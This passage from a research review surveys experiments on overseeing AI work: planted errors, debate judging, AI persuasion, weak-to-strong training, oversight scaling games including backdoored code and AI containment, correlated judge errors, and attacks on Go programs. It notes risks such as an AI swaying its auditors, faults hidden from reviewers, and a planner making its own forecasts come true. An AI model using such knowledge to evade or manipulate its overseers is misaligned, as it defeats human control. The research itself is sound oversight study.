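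In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI judge's scores for teaching videos by shifting 34 of them by at least two points. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten criteria, from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then saw the AI's score and reasons and recorded how far they agreed. The analysis covered 26 of the altered scores. The researchers excluded the other eight because the experts' consensus was unclear or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them about the planted errors.

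The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. A neutral response to a planted error counted as a miss. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, which swap the worst possible score for the best or the reverse. They caught 51% of the errors that gave undeserved praise and 40% of those that gave undeserved criticism.

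The 10% false-alarm rate would be a practical problem if the AI judge were usually right. Suppose it gets one score in 20 wrong. Among 1,000 scores, experts with these rates would catch 22 of the 50 errors and miss 28, but they would also object to 95 of the 950 correct scores. About four in five of their objections would be mistaken, and whoever received them might reasonably start to ignore them.

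The experiment's figures are hard to apply to code or proofs for two reasons. First, there was no firm answer key. One researcher decided the right scores after reading the AI's comments, and the experts agreed only moderately when they worked alone, so some of the misses may be differences of opinion about teaching. Second, the experts committed to a score before they saw the AI's. They rarely changed it afterwards, even when the AI was right, but a reviewer who sees the AI's verdict first would probably defer to it more.

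One mistake in the videos was purely factual. A lesson on meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed DNA copying in a stage that begins only after the copying is complete. All 12 experts accepted the explanation when they worked alone, though one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge flagged the error. Delegated review was better than inspection here because the AI knew more biology.

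How an AI presents its advice also affects how often people follow it when it is wrong. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and to choose the provision of German law that each post broke. They randomly assigned participants to work unaided, to see one provision suggested by an AI with a short reason, or to see AI arguments for and against several provisions. In both groups with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about another.

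When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often than people who saw a single suggestion. Their wrong choices also tended to be legally closer to the right one, particularly when the AI's own error was a near miss or an overly broad provision. Correct single suggestions sped up decisions. But single suggestions did not improve the reasons people gave for their reports, compared with working unaided, and sometimes made them worse. For delegated review, this suggests asking the AI to argue both for and against its verdict, and accepting that people will take longer.

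### Judges who have only the arguments

Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which each side has an advocate that tries to win. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) with 21 human judges, selected from 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well.

Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science fiction story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, and argued for different answers to a question about it. Human judges, who never saw the story, read up to 900 words of argument over three rounds. A program marked each quotation that matched the story, and the researchers told the judges to trust only the marked quotations. For comparison, judges also questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

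The judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with only the question and the two answers. People who had the story scored 89% in earlier research, which Khan and colleagues regard as a low estimate for these questions. One of the two answers was always wrong, so judges in the debates approved a wrong answer 12% of the time. That is far below the false approval rates that Wen and colleagues recorded on questions from the same collection, even though their reviewers had the passage. The comparison is loose because those reviewers had only three minutes and their rate counts only cases where the model's answer was wrong. Still, a hurried reviewer may do better with 900 words of argument from two sides than with 4,000 words of source text and one side's case.

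The marked quotations reduced how much the judges had to check, because neither debater could pass off an invented passage as genuine, and a genuine passage often settles a question about a story. The judges also lacked only access to the text, and could have understood it if they had read it. It is less clear how they would have done on a disputed step in a large codebase, where they might not understand the quoted lines even if those lines were genuine.

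Khan and colleagues then made the AI advocates more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model predicted a judge would prefer. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the selection helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. A more persuasive single adviser made the judges less accurate. Persuasive skill therefore seems safe only when an equally skilled opponent argues the other side.

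That condition is important because AI systems have become very good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of them, participants discussed a British policy question by text message with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, without knowing which. The discussions typically lasted about 14 minutes, and participants rated their agreement with a position before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. These debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

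The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than that. Forty-three of the debaters received eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they did not improve significantly. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21 pence.

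Volume seems to account for most of this advantage. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When held to roughly human length and speed, the AI systems did no better than the coached debaters. Across the conditions, the number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

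The experiments do not yield a false approval rate, because nobody in these conversations was asked to check anything and a policy question has no answer key. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that an AI system could sway the people who audit it, but they did not test it. The results still matter for any reviewer who bases a decision on an AI system's own account of its work, because such an account can be long, quickly produced and full of specific claims. Most of the effect on attitudes had gone when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but this does little to reduce the risk in review, where an approval usually takes effect at once.

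Khan and colleagues' debates had two safeguards that the persuasion experiments lacked. A word limit removed the advantage of writing more, and an opponent had a strong incentive to attack false claims. A manager could easily copy both by allowing an agent 300 words to justify a change and giving a second model the same space to object. However, the human debate trials used a 2023 model, and for debate to keep working as models improve, the honest side would have to stay as persuasive as the dishonest one.

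### Short tasks with known answers

These experiments can establish causes, which records of ordinary work rarely can. Sekwenz and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of advice, so they can attribute the difference in accuracy to the advice. In EduPanel, the experts' average error against the reference scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores. EduPanel had no group that scored the videos twice without AI help, so some of this improvement may have come from practice.

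An answer key lets experimenters count errors but limits what they can study. The longest reviews in these experiments took a median of 50 minutes and covered one short piece of code. More time should lower a reviewer's error rate, and a larger, more interdependent task should raise it, but no experiment described here varied both together. OpenAI warned in its summary of CriticGPT that even an expert with a model's help may be unable to evaluate an extremely complex task.

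Faults were also far more common than in most real work. Every program in the CriticGPT tests contained a known bug, and half of the AI advice on illegal posts was wrong. If people miss more faults when faults are rare, as Naito argues, reviewers may do worse at work than in a laboratory. An experiment on week-long tasks with rare faults could settle this, but someone would first have to spend weeks establishing which work was sound.

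## Experiments in which AI models do the reviewing

Experiments with human reviewers are slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models as the reviewers. In some of these experiments, a small model supervises a much larger one, to imitate a person supervising a system more capable than any expert. Others test how well capable models review, because people may delegate reviewing to them. Companies already delegate code review to models, and CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than paid contractors did.

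### Small models as supervisors

OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments of 2023 began with a small model trained on correct answers to a task. The small model then labelled new examples, some of them wrongly, and the team trained a large model on those labels. They also trained a separate copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. The result is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

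share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and a copy of the large model trained on correct answers scores 90%. The share recovered is then one half. A large model that copied all the small model's answers, including the wrong ones, would recover nothing. Researchers hope that a large model has already learned a good deal about the task in earlier training, so that even faulty labels are enough for it to identify the task.

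The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, large students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest often recovered more than half. When finding the best move in chess puzzles, students could recover over 40% if the supervisor was not much smaller than the student, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. Results were worst for predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, where students usually recovered about 10%. Reward models do this task, so it is the closest of the three to how companies train chatbots.

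OpenAI then tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. On the language tasks, this raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between student and supervisor. Training models of intermediate size in turn, each on labels from the one before, helped in chess but gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on the preference task.

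The students did copy some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between student and supervisor was wide, the student's accuracy often peaked partway through training and then fell as it learned the mistakes. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically, tracing the student's limits to the supervisor's errors and to training too hard on its labels. Weak supervisors also become less consistent on data unlike what they learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes using several supervisors and learning during training how much weight to give each.

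OpenAI could calculate the share of the gap recovered only because it had the correct answers. On work that nobody can evaluate, a supervisor would not know whether the student had recovered 80% of the gap or 10%. Weak-to-strong training might therefore improve the work without making it easier to review.

### Weak judges of debates

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with model judges. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides of two-choice questions from nine collections. The judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. For comparison, the judges also answered alone, or questioned a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

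Debate beat the single adviser on every type of task, but it did not always beat having the judge answer alone. On questions about an article that only the debaters could read, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, although all the judges did better still when they read the article themselves. On questions in subjects such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 gained slightly, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain and Gemma 7B did worse than it did alone. The high accuracy that Khan and colleagues found on story questions may therefore not carry over to judges who lack skill.

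Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between debates with one round and debates with three, although extra rounds should help in theory. This is weak evidence against the theory, because they prompted the models to debate but did not train them to win.

When the stronger model could choose which answer to defend, it chose correctly on 71 to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Without an opponent, it persuaded the judges about equally well whether it was right or wrong. When it had an opponent, the judges rejected its wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more of its right ones. On the article questions, the judges' overall accuracy was higher without an opponent because the stronger model was usually right, so a company that compared the two methods by accuracy alone would choose the one that approved more wrong answers.

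### Oversight as a contest of skill

How quickly does oversight fail as the gap in ability widens? Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated the problem as a game between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They rated both with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's score is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

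p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Each model has a separate score for each role in each game. When the scores are equal, the overseer has an even chance of winning, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues related these scores to the model's general ability, which they measured using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. In their formula, a model's score in a game stays flat while the model is too weak to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once further ability no longer helps.

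| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers look for one secret enemy | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two debaters | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | A reviewer looks for a hidden fault in a program | Opponents improve faster | 10.0% |
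| Wargames | A monitor tries to contain an AI in a simulated company | Overseers improve, opponents hardly do | 9.4% |

The last column shows the gap in general ability, not in game scores. The figure for debate is much better than the others partly because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

These estimates already allow for chained oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Shorter steps are easier, but every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose that the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game against an opponent of equal general ability, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's score. Against an opponent 400 points more capable, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of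 the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time but all four succeed only 52% of the time, which is little better than a single step. Where an equally capable opponent has the advantage, Engels and colleagues found that a single step is generally best if both sides improve at the same rate.

They never ran such a chain, but calculated its results from single contests by assuming that the steps are independent. A fault that got past one overseer might weaken every later one. The code game was also simpler than real review. People could often spot the faults easily, and stronger models did better because more of their faults worked, not because they hid them better. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts. The differences between games are more informative, because they suggest that an overseer's chance of success depends on the form of the review as well as on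 the gap in ability.

### Finding faults in research

An AI that reviews long work for a person has to find the faults in it. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the work of research agents, which search for sources and write reports from them. A language model inserted a single fault, such as a citation to a source that didn't support the claim, into an agent's record or final report. Two annotators checked that each fault was genuine. An AI judge then scored the original and the altered version separately, and succeeded if it gave the original a higher score.

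The REFLECT benchmark has 472 such pairs, and the team tested 14 judges on it. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex did best on faults in tool use (54.5%) and in the final report (47.5%). The best score on faults in the agent's reasoning was 45.7%, from GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Equal scores counted as failures, so these results don't mean that the judges were guessing, though a judge that gives faulty and sound work the same score has still missed the fault. A judge that never noticed any difference would score zero, as Qwen3-32B did on reasoning.

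GPT-5.4 caught ten of the eleven cases in which an agent had picked the wrong tool, but only 37% of those in which the agent's sources didn't support what it wrote. A person relying on GPT-5.4's review would also have trouble catching the unsupported claims, because the text may look fine until someone opens the source.

Judges did better when they scored a single step or passage. On reasoning faults, GPT-5.4 rose from 37% to 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24% to 55%. Scores on reports were similar. However, the researchers knew where each fault was. A reviewer who didn't know this would have to submit every step, and would still need the whole report read to notice that it had drifted from the question.

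REFLECT gives no comparable score for people. Its annotators had a far easier task, because they saw the altered words highlighted and knew which fault to expect. All its judges also predate GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested those two models and Grok 4.5 as judges, and the three averaged 92% on a general collection of paired answers and 71% on one about safety. These figures are not evidence that newer models would do well on REFLECT, because the judges only had to pick the better of two answers, and guessing would score 50%.

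### Shared blind spots

Adding a second AI judge helps less when both judges tend to err on the same items. On the general collection, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges each err on 8% of items and their errors have that correlation, both will be wrong on about 48 items in 1,000, and the second will catch only about 40% of the first one's errors. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 6 items in 1,000, and the second would catch 92%.

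Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. By this measure, the three judges provide as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time on the general collection, barely better than their average of 92%. On the safety collection it was right 68% of the time, which is below their average of 71%.

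The problem is probably worse when the reviewer resembles the author. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. They measured the similarity between two models by how often both gave the same answer, beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy.

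In one example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. If the small Qwen model's written answers were no more accurate than its multiple-choice ones, the large Qwen model accepted at least half of the wrong ones.

Choosing a reviewer from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. But in Hossain and colleagues' newer tests, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's Gemini models did with one another. Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If that continues, choosing a reviewer from another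 company will help less over time.

A second person may add more independent evidence than a second model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is approximate.

Some apparent blind spots in AI reviewers may be faults in the human ratings used as the answer key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models scoring work against written criteria repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge. Shared training could explain this, but so could human raters following unwritten conventions. The study's data could not distinguish between these explanations.

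Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of items with trusted answers to find which judges make mistakes on the same items. They also tested a panel that combined six leading models with five weaker ones, whose errors were quite different from those of the leading models. Weaker reviewers add independent evidence but also make more mistakes. The mixed panel beat the three leading judges on the safety collection, 71% to 68%, but did slightly worse on the general one, 92% to 93%.

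### Small models in place of people

Strong and weak models make different errors, which is a problem for experiments that use small models in place of people. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small ones. A large model that doesn't share its supervisor's mistakes may ignore them more easily. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones.

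Human mistakes may be easier for a model to copy than a weaker model's mistakes. Large models learn from human writing, which contains human misconceptions. OpenAI warned that a future model might predict what its supervisor would say. It also noted that its test tasks probably appeared in some form in the models' training text. Knowledge that no person has would not appear there in the same way, and might be harder to draw out. For both reasons, the 2023 results probably overstate how well human supervision would work.

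The results of the debate experiments seem to carry over better to human judges, at least on which method works better. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that debate beat the single adviser with human judges as well as with model judges. In the human trials, many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Experiments with model judges may therefore show which review method is better, but not how many errors a person would miss. OpenAI suggested checking its own analogy more directly, by having third-grade children supervise its strongest models and comparing the results.

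## Chess, Go and strategic planning

Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, and Go programs since 2016. Researchers can therefore study supervisors who are weaker than the system by using human players, without a small model to stand in for them. Professionals in both games study the programs' moves, so board games offer the longest record of experts trying to understand plans better than their own.

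The most famous of these moves came in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where human players would rarely have put one so early. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) call the move exceptionally strong in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They write that it surprised both Lee and the commentators, and that people still discuss it as an example of superhuman knowledge.

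AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in the game, but the win is poor evidence that move 37 was good. The program made about a hundred other moves, and nobody can replay the game against the same Lee Sedol without move 37. Judging the move itself requires analysing the position, which other Go programs now do better than any human.

### Endgame tablebases

Computers have solved every chess position with seven pieces or fewer. An endgame tablebase lists every position with a given set of pieces, the result if both sides play perfectly, and how many moves a win takes. A program builds the tablebase by working backwards from every possible checkmate. It first marks the positions from which White can give mate in one move, then the positions in which every Black move leads to one of those. It continues in this way until it finds no more wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws.

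The endgame of king and queen against king has fewer than 40,000 positions, counting symmetrical ones once. The seven-piece endgame tables, completed in 2018, cover about 424 trillion positions and take up 18.4 terabytes. Their longest forced win takes 549 moves. In another position, White needs 200 moves to force mate and doesn't move the pawn until move 119. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of similar wins that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

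A person checking one position a second would need over 13 million years to inspect the whole tablebase, but each entry is easy to check. If an entry gives White a mate in three, White must have a move after which every Black reply leads to a position listed as mate in two or less. A program can compare every entry with its neighbours without following any plan, much as Lean checks a proof. Strategies generally have no short proof that they work, but a tablebase serves as a long one that still fits on a few hard disks.

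Human experts had made mistakes about much simpler endings. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops by forming a fortress. Tablebases showed that the bishops generally win, though mate can take 78 moves. They also exposed errors in many composed chess puzzles, including a group based on the belief that a queen and bishop could not beat two rooks.

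Some tablebases ignore the chess rule that lets either player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. They therefore list some positions as wins that are draws in a real game. These entries are correct under the rules the program assumed, but they can mislead a player who doesn't know what those rules were.

Nobody can extend this method to the whole game. The eight-piece tables would need to cover about 38 quadrillion positions, and a game begins with 32 pieces. Outside simple endings, people have to learn what they can from programs that play extremely well but whose moves nobody has proved correct.

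### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a search through possible continuations with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal representations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the match is incomplete. It examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level, and detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with 50 to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which account for more of the network's strength.

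Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked. They represented each concept as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a pattern in the network's activity. AlphaZero's search gives a line of play that it prefers and others that it considers worse. The researchers looked for a v such that

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line and of a worse one. The pattern is then at least as strong all along the preferred line. (If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality points the other way.) Many lists satisfy this condition, so they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which sets most of the numbers to zero and removes irrelevant detail. They took their positions from cases in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because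 these were likely to involve ideas that it had learned late in training.

The researchers then tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. Before this training, the earlier version chose the full version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions, tested it on the others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

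To test for novelty, the researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both filters. The rejected candidates were not necessarily beyond human understanding, since many were already familiar to players or applied to only one position.

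One surviving concept produced a plan that seems to waste time. The grandmaster who studied the position moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop further along the same diagonal, where a pawn can attack it, and then retreats to the grandmaster's square. Black's extra pawn move leaves a weakness beside Black's king. White can now give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and stand better, whereas without the pawn move White would be losing.

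Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the teaching experiment. Each first tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, including the sequences of moves it had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

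| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and the sample is too small to support much more. The study had no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles, so the lessons may only have encouraged the players to look for strange moves, though people at this level do that anyway. A solution also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, which is probably the best move available, but this can't be confirmed with a tablebase. The first version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes cases in which a player mentioned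 AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one, so the scores may understate what the players had understood.

The grandmasters' task was harder than a test of review needs to be, because they had to find the plan, whereas a reviewer sees the plan and has to decide whether to accept it. After seeing the solutions, one player described an idea as very nice but hard to spot, which suggests that experts can appreciate plans they would not have found. That is encouraging, but confirming that a plan works against every reply takes much more than appreciating a few lines of play.

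The players also learned from examples, without a written explanation. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the bishop concept in words but admitted it wasn't clear exactly what two of its puzzles had in common. A reviewer who learns this way may get better at recognising good plans without being able to write down a standard that other reviewers could apply.

### The hidden weakness in Go programs

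KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Professionals and enthusiasts have used it to practise and to analyse their games since its release in 2019. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found that a program too weak to beat human amateurs could beat KataGo almost every time.

The researchers trained this attacker by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could make only legal moves, but it could use KataGo's network to predict the replies. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained it again against the repaired program, and it found a much more serious weakness.

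The new attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million search steps per move, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

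People could understand the trick. A Go expert on the team learned it from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several of the best Go programs.

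Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, although KataGo had been in public use for about three years. KataGo's ordinary games were unlikely to reveal it, because sensible opponents don't play that way. Asking KataGo to assess such a position was unlikely to help either, because its assessment was wrong. A program searching for ways to beat KataGo found the flaw, and people could then inspect the losing games and reproduce the result. Having machines search for failures and people examine them seems more promising than asking experts to study a strong system's successes.

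The flaw was much harder to repair than to find. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the trick was already under way. This worked against the original attacker, but after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it began winning again with a variation on the trick. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports further attacks on later versions.

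| KataGo version | Search steps per move | Best attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the table doesn't show a steady trend. In early 2024 the developers added positions from two newer attacks to KataGo's training, but the researchers still trained another successful attacker. The repairs made attacks harder, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more such training might eventually make them impractical. But a reviewer who saw the May 2023 version defeat the original attacker would have been wrong to conclude that the weakness was gone.

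Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually fragile. But KataGo was far better at its task than most AI systems are at theirs, and its developers had trained it against an opponent from the beginning. Strength in ordinary play therefore seems a poor guarantee against someone looking for a weakness.

### Plans without a scoreboard

Researchers could learn all this about KataGo because Go has fixed rules, a clear result and an unlimited supply of games. Plans in business, government and war rarely have any of these. If a planner succeeds 60% of the time, an observer needs about 150 results to have an 80% chance of showing that it does better than a coin toss. KataGo can play that many games quickly, but a company that makes one large acquisition a year would need about 150 years to produce as many results.

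A company also can't go back and try the alternative. If profits rise after it closes a factory, they might have risen further with the factory open. In chess, an analyst who doubts a move can set up the position again and play something else.

Plans can also change the outcomes people use to judge them. A government that predicts a fuel shortage may cause one by prompting drivers to fill their tanks. If it moves troops to a border and no attack follows, the troops may have deterred the enemy, or the enemy may never have intended to attack. The two cases look the same from outside, so a reviewer who counts the quiet border as a success could keep approving a useless plan for years.

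Military plans are also hard to judge because the enemy tries to make them fail. An enemy is more like the program that beat KataGo than like an ordinary Go player, so a plan's record against ordinary opposition may be a poor guide to how it will hold up. Planners can have a second AI system attack the plan in a simulation, which seems well worth doing. But the simulation covers only the moves its designers included, so a plan that survives it may still fail because of something they left out, just as some tablebase wins become draws under the fifty-move rule.

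Without a result to check, reviewers have to rely on expert opinion. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) measured how far experts agree about executive decisions. Forty-seven people with business experience in Europe wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. A question might involve a staffing decision in Germany that requires consulting a works council. The person who wrote each question also wrote a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should do. Six AI models answered the questions, and two experts independently graded every answer without knowing which model had written it.

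The researchers measured agreement between the two experts with Kendall's τ, which compares how they order each pair of answers:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between rankings, is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. It was 0.34 for the experts' preferences and 0.43 for rankings based on the checklist. Ignoring ties, two experts put a pair of answers in the same order about 67% of the time by preference and 72% with the checklist, compared with 50% by chance. The models ranged from strong to fairly weak, which should have made many comparisons easy. Experts would probably agree less often about two plans of similar quality.

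This inspection was also slow. The answers averaged about 7,500 words, and an expert needed around five hours to grade the six answers to one question, or about 50 minutes each. The whole evaluation took more than 4,000 hours.

Arnal and colleagues counted a question as solved if the answer met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on general qualities such as reasoning. Anthropic's Fable 5 solved the most questions, 56.9%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 51.3%. The weakest model, Mistral Large, solved 18.4%. Human experts' answers to 33 of the questions scored 92.4%. The researchers conclude that the models fall well short of professional standards.

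The design probably exaggerates that gap. Question writers had to revise each question or its checklist until a smaller Anthropic model met no more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average, so the collection excludes questions on which that model scored well. The same people wrote the human answers, so they knew what the graders would look for. The researchers work for a company, Sovrano AI. They did not test whether any of the recommendations worked in practice, so the scores measure how closely an answer matches professional opinion. An unfamiliar plan that was better than the professionals' own, as AlphaGo's move 37 was, might well have scored badly.

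Averaging removes much of the disagreement when the aim is to compare models. Arnal and colleagues could rank the six models reliably with about 100 questions. But a board of directors deciding whether to approve a merger has only one plan to judge. It can ask more experts, each of whom would need 50 minutes or more, but this won't correct a mistake that the whole profession makes.

Arnal and colleagues also tried delegated review, with DeepSeek v4-Pro as the judge. Its rankings agreed with those of individual experts (τ of 0.47 to 0.51) more than the experts agreed with one another. They dismiss this as an artefact because the AI judge exaggerated the differences between models. It gave Fable 5 an average of 4.54, compared with 4.14 from people, and Mistral Large 2.72, compared with 3.04. Dismissing the result seems too harsh, since the judge put all six models in the same order as the experts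 did, and an exaggerated scale is easier to correct than a wrong order. But a judge that reproduces expert opinion also reproduces the experts' errors, which only real outcomes could reveal.

Some outcomes arrive before the final one. A planner can attach dated forecasts to a plan, such as an 80% chance of 1,000 customers in Poland by June, and a reviewer can score each of them when the date comes. A common penalty, the Brier score, is

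(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Polish forecast costs 0.04 if the customers arrive and 0.64 if they don't, while a forecaster who always answers 50% pays 0.25 every time. A few dozen such forecasts would give a reviewer some idea of whether the planner understands the market, years before anyone knows whether the expansion paid off.

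The method works best for events that the planner can't influence. If the company rejects a plan, forecasts that depend on it going ahead can't be scored, so nobody learns which plans reviewers were wrong to reject. If the company accepts the plan, a planner that also sets prices can make its forecast of 1,000 customers come true by selling at a loss.

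## Field data on AI-written code

Reviewers can run a program repeatedly, which they can't do with a merger. Software companies also keep records of who wrote each change, who approved it and how long approval took. These records show how code review has changed in ordinary work as AI has taken over much of the coding.

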